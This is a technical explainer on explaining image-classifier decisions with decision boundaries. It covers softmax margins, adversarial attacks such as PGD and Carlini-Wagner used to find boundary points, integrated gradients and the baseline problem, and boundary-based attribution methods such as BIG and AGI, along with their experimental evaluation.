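# Using adversarial examples to explain a neural network's decision boundaries

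## Classifiers, adversarial examples and integrated gradients

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "killer whale". Feature attribution methods explain a single classification by giving each input feature (in an image, each pixel) a score for how much it contributed to the output. Many of these methods measure contributions by comparing the input with a second one, and the result depends heavily on which second input the user picks. Since about 2020, several research groups have taken that second input from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that a search procedure has changed slightly so that the classifier's prediction changes. It therefore lies at or just past the border between two classes, and the way the model's output changes between that border and the original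 input offers an explanation of why the original received its class.

### Scores, margins and decision boundaries

A classifier computes a number for every class, the class score $f_k(x)$ for class $k$ at input $x$, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

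Scores of 5, 3 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The conversion preserves the order of the classes, and only the differences between scores matter to it: adding 10 to all three scores leaves every probability where it was. The difference that matters most here is the margin, the score of the predicted class $c$ minus the score of a rival class $k$:

$$m_k(x) = f_c(x) - f_k(x)$$

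Under softmax, the margin $m_k$ gives odds of $p_c/p_k = e^{m_k}$, so the margin of 2 in the example makes the first class about 7.4 times as probable as the second.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, so the margin between them is zero. With only two classes, each has a probability of one half at the boundary. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes, and two of them can tie for first place at any probability from one in a thousand to one half. A boundary point may therefore have two likely classes and 998 negligible ones, or no likely class at all.

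Suppose first that every score is a linear function of the input, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. The boundary between $c$ and $k$ is then a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the vector $w_c - w_k$ is perpendicular to it. Each entry of this normal vector is the rate at which the margin changes as one feature changes. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of the vector. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that the normal vector is the only faithful explanation for a linear classifier with two classes. Other directions may also raise the score, but they do not describe where the boundary lies.

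Neural networks are not linear, but the most common kind is piecewise linear. It is built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which takes a weighted sum $z$ of the values in the previous layer and outputs $\max(0, z)$. A unit is active when its sum is positive, and passes the sum on unchanged; when the sum is negative, it is inactive and outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, each unit computes either a weighted sum or a constant zero, so the whole network is a single linear function of its input. When the input moves far enough to switch a unit on or off, the network computes a different linear function. The input space therefore divides into many flat-sided regions, with one linear function in each, and the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at the edges of the regions.

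The smallest useful example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients. It has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that, so this network has two linear regions. If a rival class has a constant score of one half, the decision boundary is at $x = 0.5$.

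### Attacks as a way to find the boundary

An attack is the search procedure that produces an adversarial example. An untargeted attack accepts any class other than the original, while a targeted attack aims at a class the user has chosen. The large number of features is a major reason these searches succeed with changes too small for a person to notice. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, point out that an image for the classifier VGG-16 has 50,176 pixels, and that many tiny effects on single pixels add up to a large change in the output. In a linear region, if every feature moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin, the margin falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of features, even though no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

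Most attacks use the gradient, the list of slopes of some output with respect to each input feature, which a network's software can compute in one backward pass. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the error measure that training minimizes) for the correct class, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the same amount:

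$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

The step is optimal if the loss is linear over the whole distance, but usually the step leaves the region where the gradient is accurate.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes this by taking many small signed steps, recomputing the gradient after each, and clipping any change to a feature that exceeds $\varepsilon$. PGD looks for any misclassified input within this limit, so the one it finds need not be close to the boundary. Bisection can then find a boundary point on the straight line between the original and the adversarial example. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half on which the prediction changes, and repeats. Because the scores vary continuously, there must be a tie somewhere on the line, and twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth of the line's length. The resulting point is on the boundary but is not necessarily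 the boundary point nearest the original.

Other attacks aim at minimum distance from the start. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear at the current point, computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class, and jumps to the nearest one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{m_k(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla m_k(x_t) \rVert^2}\, \nabla m_k(x_t)$$

In a truly linear classifier the first jump would land exactly on the boundary. In a network it lands somewhere nearby, and the procedure repeats from there until the prediction changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead treats the search as an optimization problem. In its untargeted form it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

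$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \max\left(0,\ \min_k m_k(x + \delta)\right)$$

where the first term penalizes distance and the second penalizes any remaining lead of the original class. The second term vanishes once some rival has caught up, so the minimum tends to lie right at the boundary. The attack tries several values of $\lambda$ to find the best balance. It is slower than PGD and generally finds closer points.

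None of these searches is guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example. That example lies exactly on the boundary, where two class scores are equal, a fact used in a proof in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019). Finding it is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so an algorithm that did it quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists. The difficulty comes from the number of regions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that an exact method that handles each unit's active and inactive cases separately can face up to $2^n$ sub-problems for $n$ units. Their algorithm avoids most of this splitting, but according to Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, it can still take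 a few hours to check one input on a network with 300 hidden units, while a modern image classifier has millions.

Approximating the minimum distance well is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bound within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons, at least when distance means the sum of the changes to all features. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether the output reaches zero for any input between 0 and 1 is NP-complete, even for networks with a single input and at most four units per layer. If the output is a margin, this means deciding whether a short line contains a boundary point. Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, adding random noise to every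 weight does not remove the worst cases, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

These theorems concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are among them. For some inputs, the nearest boundary point is easy to find. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) showed that a single projection finds it when the boundary of the local linear function is closer to the input than the edge of the linear region is. Wang and colleagues suspect that this seldom happens in practice, because one-step attacks would then do as well as iterated ones, and they do not. So every explanation method that refers to "the nearest boundary" uses the nearest point that an attack found, and the true boundary may be closer.

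### From gradients to integrated gradients

The oldest gradient-based explanation is the saliency map, the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the input, $\partial f_c(x) / \partial x$. In a linear model, its entries are the weights, which a statistician would inspect anyway. In a deep network, it has two defects, the first of which is noise. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself, so an explanation based on the gradient would flicker from frame to frame.

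The other is saturation. In the one-ReLU network above, the output at $x = 2$ is 1 and the output at $x = 0$ is 0, so the input evidently matters. Yet the function is flat at $x = 2$, the gradient is zero, and the saliency map assigns the only feature no importance at all. (An attack that started from $x = 2$ would have the same problem, with no slope to follow.) Softmax adds a further source of flatness. The gradient of the winning probability works out as

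$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_k p_k\, \nabla m_k$$

and when the model is nearly certain, every rival's $p_k$ is close to zero and the whole sum shrinks with it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the output of an image classifier, Inception V4, as a photograph faded in from black. The score of the correct class climbed early, while the picture was still very dark, and then barely moved.

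Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a comparison input to the actual one. Sundararajan and colleagues call the comparison input the baseline, $x'$, and define the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature. In the one-ReLU network with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average slope is one half and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the increase in the output.

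A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Wang and colleagues explain the formula geometrically for ReLU networks. The gradient is constant within each linear region, so IG adds up the gradients of the regions the line crosses, weighting each by the length of line inside it.

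What recommends this formula over any other? An attribution has as many unknowns as the input has features and only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many answers fit, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, observe. Sundararajan and colleagues had tried to settle the matter by experiment and concluded that no test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model. They turned to axioms instead, of which four recur throughout the later work:

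- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and receive different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (A second part of the axiom requires a zero for any feature on which the function does not depend.)
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their internals work.
- Completeness: the attributions sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$.
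- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The saliency map fails the first part of sensitivity, as the flat network shows. Completeness implies this part and can also be checked in practice. If the attributions do not add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and the baseline, the sum that approximates the integral needs more points.

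The straight line is one choice among many. For any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input, the more general formula is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\, \frac{d \gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Every such path method satisfies implementation invariance and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. This matters because some boundary-based methods follow curved paths, and researchers disagree about which axioms those methods satisfy. Even for straight lines, the axioms do not settle everything. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path. Shapley-Shubik, which averages over several paths, gives each feature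 half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

### The baseline problem

All four axioms hold for any baseline, so they cannot be used to choose one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an input that conveys no signal and receives a score near zero, and for images they proposed an all-black one. With that baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so those pixels get zero attribution no matter how the model uses them. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed this effect on a photograph of a killer whale, where IG left the black parts of the animal unmarked. In their medical analogy, a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is a vector of zeros, so IG attributes none of a high-risk prediction to blood sugar, even though a reading of 0 would be fatal.

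Changing the baseline's color only moves the blind spot to pixels of the new color. Wang and colleagues compared black and white baselines on pictures of dogs. When the baseline had the opposite color to the dog, more of the dog received attribution, and when it had the same color, the background received more. Sturmfels and colleagues tried several other reasonable baselines, found that they highlight different regions of the same photograph, and did not name a best one. Each has a drawback. The image farthest from the original in pixel values has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy gives more attribution to fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth areas. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines, such as a sample of the training images, reduces the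 effect of these chance matches but takes more computation, and the user must choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

The problem also arises outside photographs of animals. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, list studies of brain scans and geoscience data in which changing the baseline changed the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the baseline as one of five choices behind any attribution, and argue that an attribution means little unless its author reports those choices. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend zero as the natural reference for pixel values, as a stationary road is for the speed of a car.

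### How researchers score an explanation

Nobody knows in advance what a correct attribution looks like, so researchers compare methods with indirect tests, whose weaknesses they dispute. Most of the experiments use three kinds of score.

To compute the insertion score, the experimenter starts with a blank or blurred image, restores the original pixels from highest to lowest attribution, and records the model's confidence in the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A high score is good because it means that restoring the top-ranked pixels was enough to recover the prediction.

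To compute the deletion score, the experimenter removes pixels from the full image, again starting with the highest-ranked, and records how the confidence falls. The score is again the area under the curve, but here a lower value is better.

A localization score measures how much of an attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A high score counts as good, on the assumption that the model relies on the object and not its surroundings.

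### Letting the boundary supply the baseline

A black image baseline reflects a human idea of "nothing". A classifier may well assign it a class with confidence, and it has no connection to the particular decision being explained. The methods in this field replace it with a point that depends on the model. They run an attack from the input, take the boundary point or adversarial example it finds, and add up gradients between that point and the input. Morasso and colleagues argue that a baseline should be neutral, and that an input is neutral for a classifier when the classes tie. Wang and colleagues argue from geometry that a line from a black image crosses many regions that may have little to do with the input, whereas a line from a nearby boundary point stays among the regions around the input.

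Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, warned that an adversarial example would make a poor baseline even if its score were zero, because the attributions could include artifacts of the perturbation. Samek and colleagues likewise list finding a reference point that is close to the data and not adversarial among the basic difficulties of explanation. Supporters of adversarial baselines accept the risk because these baselines link the explanation directly to the decision. In the one-ReLU network, the boundary lies at $x = 0.5$. The line from there to the input at $x = 2$ has length 1.5, and a third of it has slope 1, so the attribution is 0.5. This equals the margin by which the class beats its rival. The same holds in general because the margin is zero on the boundary, so by completeness, attributions of the margin that start from a boundary point must add up to the winning class's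 whole lead.

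## Explaining a decision by the nearest boundary

Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classifier's decision should describe the decision boundary, because the label depends only on which side of the boundary the input falls. A photograph is labeled "goldfinch", for example, because it lies on the goldfinch side. Two networks with the same boundaries classify every input alike, even if one assigns scores ten times as large as the other. If the boundary is flat, the direction perpendicular to it describes it.

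A linear classifier with two classes has only one boundary, and the shortest path to it always runs along the boundary's normal vector. The older methods already return this vector for every input, up to scale and a constant shift. They include the saliency map, the integral in IG before the formula multiplies it by the change in each feature, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. The linear case therefore gives no reason to prefer one method to another, but deep networks do, because their gradient at the input can differ from the direction of the nearest boundary.

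### A gradient can point to a boundary that does not exist

The gradient at an input to a ReLU network describes only the linear region containing that input. If the nearest piece of the decision boundary crosses that region, the gradient of the margin is perpendicular to that piece. If the boundary lies farther out, the gradient is perpendicular to a hypothetical surface where the region's linear function would reach zero if extended beyond the region's edge.

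A margin with two features and one ReLU is enough to show this:

$$m(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$$

At the input $(0, 2)$ the unit is active, the margin is 3 and its gradient is $(2, 2)$, so the two features look equally important. The linear approximation at this input puts the nearest boundary point at $(-0.75, 1.25)$, about 1.06 away. But the unit is inactive there and the true margin is 1.25, so this point is not on the boundary. The nearest real boundary point is $(0, 0)$, at a distance of 2. The unit is inactive there too, and the gradient is $(0, 1)$, so the first feature has no influence on the margin near that point.

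Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020), when they built a program to check whether any boundary lies within a given distance of an input. The program goes through the linear regions around the input, extends each boundary it finds indefinitely, and projects the input onto it. Sometimes the projected point still has the original class, because the real boundary does not reach that far. The program then cannot determine whether another part of that boundary lies within the distance, so it returns "unknown". On four small networks that classify handwritten digits, this happened for 7 to 16 of 100 inputs when the program stopped at the first such case. Those networks had at most 180 hidden units and were trained for robustness, so the rate may be quite different in an ordinary image classifier.

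The measurement for larger networks is less direct. In slides on their paper, Wang and colleagues compare the gradient at the input with the gradient at the nearest boundary point their search found. They use the cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two perpendicular ones. It was 0.28 (an angle of roughly 44 degrees) for a standard ImageNet model and 0.44 (roughly 56 degrees) for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The angles are much smaller in robust models. So in a standard model, the saliency map is a poor substitute for the gradient at the boundary.

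### The two boundary-based methods

If the gradient at the input is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to move to the boundary and compute the gradient there. Let $x'$ be the closest adversarial example to $x$, and $c$ the class the model predicts for $x$. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is

$$\mathrm{BSM}(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x')}{\partial x'}$$

Wang and colleagues see a clear limitation in this definition: it captures only one flat piece of the boundary, and even a small network has many pieces near any input. Their second method, boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), therefore applies IG to the class score $f_c$ with the same point $x'$ as the baseline. In their experiments, they approximate the integral with a sum over 20 points along the line. BIG includes more than one boundary because the sum includes the gradient of every region between the boundary and the input. But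 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of these gradients are perpendicular to extensions of boundaries, which was the complaint against the saliency map. In the one-ReLU example, the upper half of the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ has the misleading gradient $(2, 2)$. This is harmless only because the first feature does not change along the line, so IG multiplies its slope by zero. BIG therefore still uses nonexistent boundaries, but only those that belong to regions between the input and the nearest real boundary.

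A linear example shows how much the new baseline can change an explanation. Suppose the margin is $2a + b - 2$ and the input is $(1, 3)$, so the margin is 3. (The example explains the margin, although BSM and BIG use the class score $f_c$.) The gradient is $(2, 1)$ everywhere. The nearest boundary point is

$$(1, 3) - \tfrac{3}{5}\,(2, 1) = (-0.2,\ 2.4)$$

From the nearest boundary point to the input, the first feature rises by 1.2 and the second by 0.6. Multiplying these changes by the slopes gives attributions of $(2.4, 0.6)$, which add up to the margin of 3. IG with a baseline of zero gives $(2, 3)$, which adds up to 5 because the margin at zero is $-2$. Changing the baseline from the nearest boundary point to zero therefore makes the second feature rank above the first.

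Both rankings are correct answers, to different questions. Setting the second feature to zero brings the margin down to 0, while setting the first to zero leaves a margin of 1. Anyone who wants to know what would happen if a feature were absent should prefer the ranking from zero. BIG instead divides the lead according to each feature's part in the shortest move that would change the decision. In a linear model with weights $w$, that works out as

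$$\mathrm{BIG}_i = m \cdot \frac{w_i^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The input's values enter the formula only through the margin, so every input to this classifier gets the same split, 80% for the first feature and 20% for the second, even an input of $(1, 300)$. This is consistent with the premise that the normal vector explains every decision of a linear classifier, but it doesn't tell a user what was unusual about a particular input. Because the formula squares the weights, no feature can count against the predicted class, which matters for the experiments.

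### Finding the boundary in practice

No practical method finds the true nearest boundary point of a large network, so Wang and colleagues run several attacks and keep the closest result. They first run PGD with increasing limits on the size of the change (seven limits for the standard ImageNet model, with up to 100 steps each), then the Carlini-Wagner attack, and then AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They measure straight-line distance, and another measure could pick out a different point.

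The extra attacks helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On a standard CIFAR-10 model, adding Carlini-Wagner reduced the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120, so the boundary points found by PGD alone were, on average, more than three times as far away. On the standard ImageNet model, it reduced the average only from 0.549 to 0.548. Adding AutoPGD didn't reduce the average on either model. On the ImageNet model, a version of BIG that used only PGD got the same localization scores as the full search.

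The bigger problem on ImageNet was that the search found an adversarial example for only 72.1% of the images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller limits they had set for the standard model. When all the attacks fail, their program uses the last point that PGD reached as the baseline, and that point still has the original class. The baseline was therefore not a boundary point for more than a quarter of the images, and the published averages for BSM and BIG presumably include these cases.

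### The localization test

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. They took 1,500 correctly classified photographs from ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and left out images in which the hand-drawn box around the object covered 80% or more of the picture. They used four measures, and a higher value is better on each:

- Overlap: the area that the box and the positively scored pixels have in common, divided by the area that they cover together.
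- Share in box: the fraction of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- Positive share: the fraction of the attribution inside the box that is positive, ignoring sign in the total.
- Concentration: how tightly the attribution inside the box clusters around its own center.

The standard model gave these averages:

| Method | Overlap | Share in box | Positive share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
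| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 4.35 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.88 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.92 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4.06 |

BIG scores better than IG on all four measures, though only modestly on overlap and share in box. SmoothGrad, which involves no boundary search, scores slightly better than BIG on share in box. It also does best on a fifth measure, the percentage of images in which the highlighted area and the box overlap by more than half. Wang and colleagues call the comparison unfair because SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoothed copy of the model and may be less faithful to the original. They may be right, but localization scores cannot test faithfulness to the original model, because they measure only where the attribution falls.

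BIG's largest advantage is in positive share, where it scores 0.87 and random signs would score 0.50. This is also the least convincing of the four, because an attack moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the predicted class's lead. When BIG multiplies that movement by the slope, the product tends to be positive, whether the pixel belongs to the object or to the background. In the linear case above, it can never be negative. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the high values for positive share and concentration may come partly from the choice of reference point.

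Their comparison across images is better evidence for the underlying idea. For each image, they measured how close the saliency map was to BSM and correlated this closeness with the saliency map's scores. The correlation was 0.40 for overlap and 0.46 for share in box. The same calculation with IG and BIG gave 0.35 and 0.30. So the closer an ordinary attribution is to its boundary-based version, the more of it tends to fall on the object. The relationship is moderate (a correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation), and for the other two measures the correlations were weak or negative.

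The result for BSM is harder to reconcile with the theory, because BSM follows most directly from the premise but scored no better than the plain saliency map on any measure. Wang and colleagues conclude that one boundary is not enough and that BIG succeeds because it includes more of them. That is possible, but BIG differs from BSM both in averaging gradients along a line and in multiplying the average by the change in each pixel. Averaging suppresses noise wherever the gradients come from, as SmoothGrad shows, and the multiplication favors positive values. Wang and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the table does not show how much of BIG's gain comes from boundaries.

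One of their examples tests more directly what the model depends on, without relying on a box drawn by a person. The model labels a photograph of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". IG with a black baseline attributed a substantial part of the prediction to the white dog, while BIG ranked the black dog first. Wang and colleagues then removed each dog in turn. Without the black dog, the prediction changed to "English foxhound", and without the white dog it stayed the same, as BIG's ranking implied. This result comes from a single picture.

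### Class score or margin?

The normal vector of the boundary between classes $c$ and $k$ is the gradient of the margin, $\nabla f_c - \nabla f_k$. BSM and BIG use only the first term, $\nabla f_c$. In a proof, Wang and colleagues treat the gradient of the model's output at the boundary as the normal. This is correct for a classifier with a single output that changes sign at the boundary, as in their linear example. With a separate score for each class, it is correct only if $\nabla f_k$ is a scalar multiple of $\nabla f_c$.

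In the simplest classifier with two scores, the input is $(a, b)$, the first class scores $a$, and the second scores $b$. For the input $(2, 1)$, the first class wins by 1, and the nearest boundary point is $(1.5, 1.5)$. From there to the input, the first feature rises by 0.5 and the second falls by 0.5. The class score depends only on $a$, so BIG gives $(0.5, 0)$. Using the margin $a - b$ instead gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Half of the first class's lead comes from $a$ being high and half from $b$ being low, so attributing only the class score leaves out $b$'s contribution. BSM has the same defect, giving $(1, 0)$ where the normal vector is $(1, -1)$.

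The error can be far larger. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change each score's gradient to anything. Adding $5b$ to both scores in the example makes them $a + 5b$ and $6b$. The boundary and predictions don't change, and the margin still gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. But the class score now gives $(0.5, -2.5)$, which would mean that the second feature counts heavily against a class that it actually helps. The winning class's score is also lower at the input than at the boundary, 7 against 9. This defeats the purpose of a boundary-based explanation, which was to depend only on where the boundaries are.

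The gradients of a trained network's class scores usually highlight recognizable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret find this puzzling, given how arbitrary such gradients could be. They propose that each class score is also a rough measure of how typical the input is of that class. In support, they found that training a network to strengthen this property made its gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and that weakening it had the opposite effect. If they are right, the gradient of the "goldfinch" score shows what makes a picture look like a goldfinch, including features that goldfinches share with every other small bird. The gradient of the margin shows what separates a goldfinch from a particular rival class.

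Another candidate is the softmax probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, recommend it for IG and similar methods because two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities and very different class scores, and an explanation should not differ between such networks. The probability's gradient also has the right direction at the boundary. Where two classes tie at one half each and no other class is likely, the gradient of the winner's probability is exactly a quarter of the gradient of the margin. Between the boundary and the input, however, the probability levels off. With two classes and a margin of 3 at the input, the factor multiplying the margin's gradient is about 5.5 times as large at the boundary as at the input. An integral of the probability's gradient therefore describes mainly the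 region next to the boundary. Authors do not always say which output they mean. Wang and colleagues, for example, use one symbol for both probabilities and class scores in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang (2022) argue that the choice makes a difference in real networks, because a feature that matters for one class may matter just as much for others. They propose subtracting from a class's attribution a weighted average of the attributions for all its rivals, with more weight on likelier rivals. For plain gradients, this gives the same direction as the gradient of the probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. On nine ImageNet networks, they changed images in small steps along the sign of each kind of gradient, moving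 no pixel value by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the gradient of the class score raised that score, while following the gradient of the margin over the strongest rival, or the weighted version, raised the probability of the class and the accuracy of the network. Eriksson and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since each gradient improves the quantity it comes from, but it shows that the gradients point in different directions in real networks, which is what matters for BSM.

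The size of the difference depends on how close the top two classes are in probability. In a second experiment, Eriksson and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network, to explain the decisions of a network that distinguishes 200 bird species. They kept the regions that counted in favor of a class, blurred the rest, and measured the probability of that class relative to the top two. The results below are for images where the second class had a probability above 0.1.

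| Class explained | Full image | Class score | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most probable | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

When the second class had a probability below 0.1, the difference disappeared, with the two methods giving 0.981 and 0.979 for the most probable class. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because the attributions for many unlikely classes tend to cancel out, and because the gradient of a dominant class is about three to four times as large as the others.

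For a confidently classified photograph, then, explaining the class score instead of the margin makes little difference. But neither reason holds at a boundary point, where two classes tie by definition and there is no reason to expect the rival's gradient to be smaller. BSM computes its gradient at such a point, where explanations of the class score and the margin are likely to differ most.

Localization tests may miss the problem, and could even reward it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based and integration-based methods localize better when they explain class scores than when they explain probabilities. If a class score measures typicality, its gradient should spread over the whole object, and a test that uses a box around the object favors that, even though the margin between two similar birds may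 depend on a patch of color on the wing.

Replacing $f_c$ with the margin in both definitions is easy, because the attack has already identified the rival class and the only extra step is to subtract one score from the other before computing the gradient. Wang and colleagues tested only the class-score versions, so BSM's disappointing results could mean either that a single boundary explains too little or that BSM never measured the boundary's direction.

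## Explaining a decision as a contrast with other classes

BIG compares a decision with only one other class, the one the attack reaches at the shortest distance. But someone who asks why a model labeled a photograph "koala" may have a particular alternative in mind, and the answer can depend on which one. The features that separate a koala from a polecat may differ from those that separate it from a roll of toilet tissue. *Why Not Other Classes?* cites arguments from philosophy and the social sciences that people who ask why an input received one label are implicitly asking why it did not receive another.

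Several methods explain why a network chose one class rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts two classes using gradients at the original, unmodified image, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, design heatmaps for the question "Why P rather than Q?" Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, use adversarial examples. In their view, classifying an image as a koala means distinguishing it from every other class the model can assign, so an explanation of the label should add up the explanations of all those distinctions. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), runs one targeted attack for each rival class and collects gradients along the way.

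### One gradient as the sum of many

The argument starts from the fact that class probabilities add up to one. If a small change to a pixel raises the probability of "koala" by 0.03, the probabilities of all the other classes together must fall by 0.03. The gradients of all the probabilities therefore add up to zero, and for the predicted class $c$ this means

$$\nabla p_c = -\sum_{k \neq c} \nabla p_k$$

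Class probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The gradient of the winning probability is therefore already a sum of contrasts, with one term for each rival class. Under softmax these terms are very unequal, because $\nabla p_k$ contains $p_k$ as a factor, and a rival with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing. Class scores cannot generally be treated the same way, because they have no fixed total and their gradients do not generally cancel.

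Pan and colleagues extend this idea from a single point to whole paths. For each rival class $k$, they look for an adversarial example $x'_k$ that the model assigns to $k$. They then reverse the curve that the attack followed, so that it runs from $x'_k$ to the input, and apply the general path formula to the predicted class's probability along it. This gives one set of attributions for each rival.

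"Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration" assumes that summing these attributions over all rival classes is equivalent to computing integrated gradients. The identity does not imply this, because it relates the gradients of different classes at one point, whereas AGI adds up the gradient of one class along many paths.

The weights on the rival classes also differ. By completeness, the attributions for one rival add up to the amount by which the predicted class's probability falls between the input and the adversarial example. Once a rival has overtaken it, the predicted class has a probability of at most one half, so for a confident prediction the fall is between about 0.5 and 1. Every rival that the attack reaches therefore has the same weight to within about a factor of two, even if the model gave it very little probability on the original input. The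 identity instead gives nearly all the weight to the most likely rivals.

### Why the path is curved

IG follows a straight line through pixel space. Pan and colleagues agree that a path should be as short as possible, since a detour may bring in information that separates the input from other examples. But they want to measure its length in the network's last hidden layer, where the network has turned the pixels into the quantities it uses to separate the classes. Each class score is usually a linear function of that layer's values $h(x)$, $f_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, so the gradient of a rival class's score with respect to $h$ is the same vector $w_k$ everywhere. Steepest ascent in the hidden layer therefore follows a straight line. Backpropagation converts gradients in the hidden layer into gradients in the pixels, so they argue that steepest ascent on the pixels traces the curve that corresponds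 to this straight line.

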